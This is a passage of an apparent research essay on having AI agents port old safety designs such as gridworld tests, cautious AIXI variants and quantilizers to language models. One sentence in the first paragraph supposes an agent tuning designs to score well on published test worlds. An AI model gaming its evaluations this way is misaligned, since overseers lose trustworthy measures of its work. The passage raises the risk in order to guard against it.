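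Old designs ought to suit this kind of research. Each has a precise definition, and many of the early tests were gridworlds with a hidden performance function that scores an agent automatically. An AI agent could rewrite those gridworlds for language models and compare a dozen designs with an ordinary baseline. The AI agent might adjust the designs until they did well on the published gridworlds, an example of Goodhart's law, so somebody would have to keep some test worlds hidden from it.

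No example of this seems to have appeared by December 2026. The nearest thing is AIXI Labs' plan to adapt Cohen's cautious versions of AIXI to agents based on language models. The lab has also discussed a language-model counterpart of Monte Carlo AIXI. It is hiring machine learning researchers for this and expects the adaptation to need somewhat new science. Wyeth, who works there, is moving from curiosity-driven theory to more direct safety research, partly because powerful AI now seems closer and earlier expectations about the limits of language models had not held up well.

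Automation would help most where the engineering is hard, as with an assistance game for language models. It would make less difference to the quantilizer that Yu and colleagues nearly built, because testing it already required little work. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues' agents worked on failures that people had already chosen and learned to measure, so someone would still have to choose the old designs for agents to work on.
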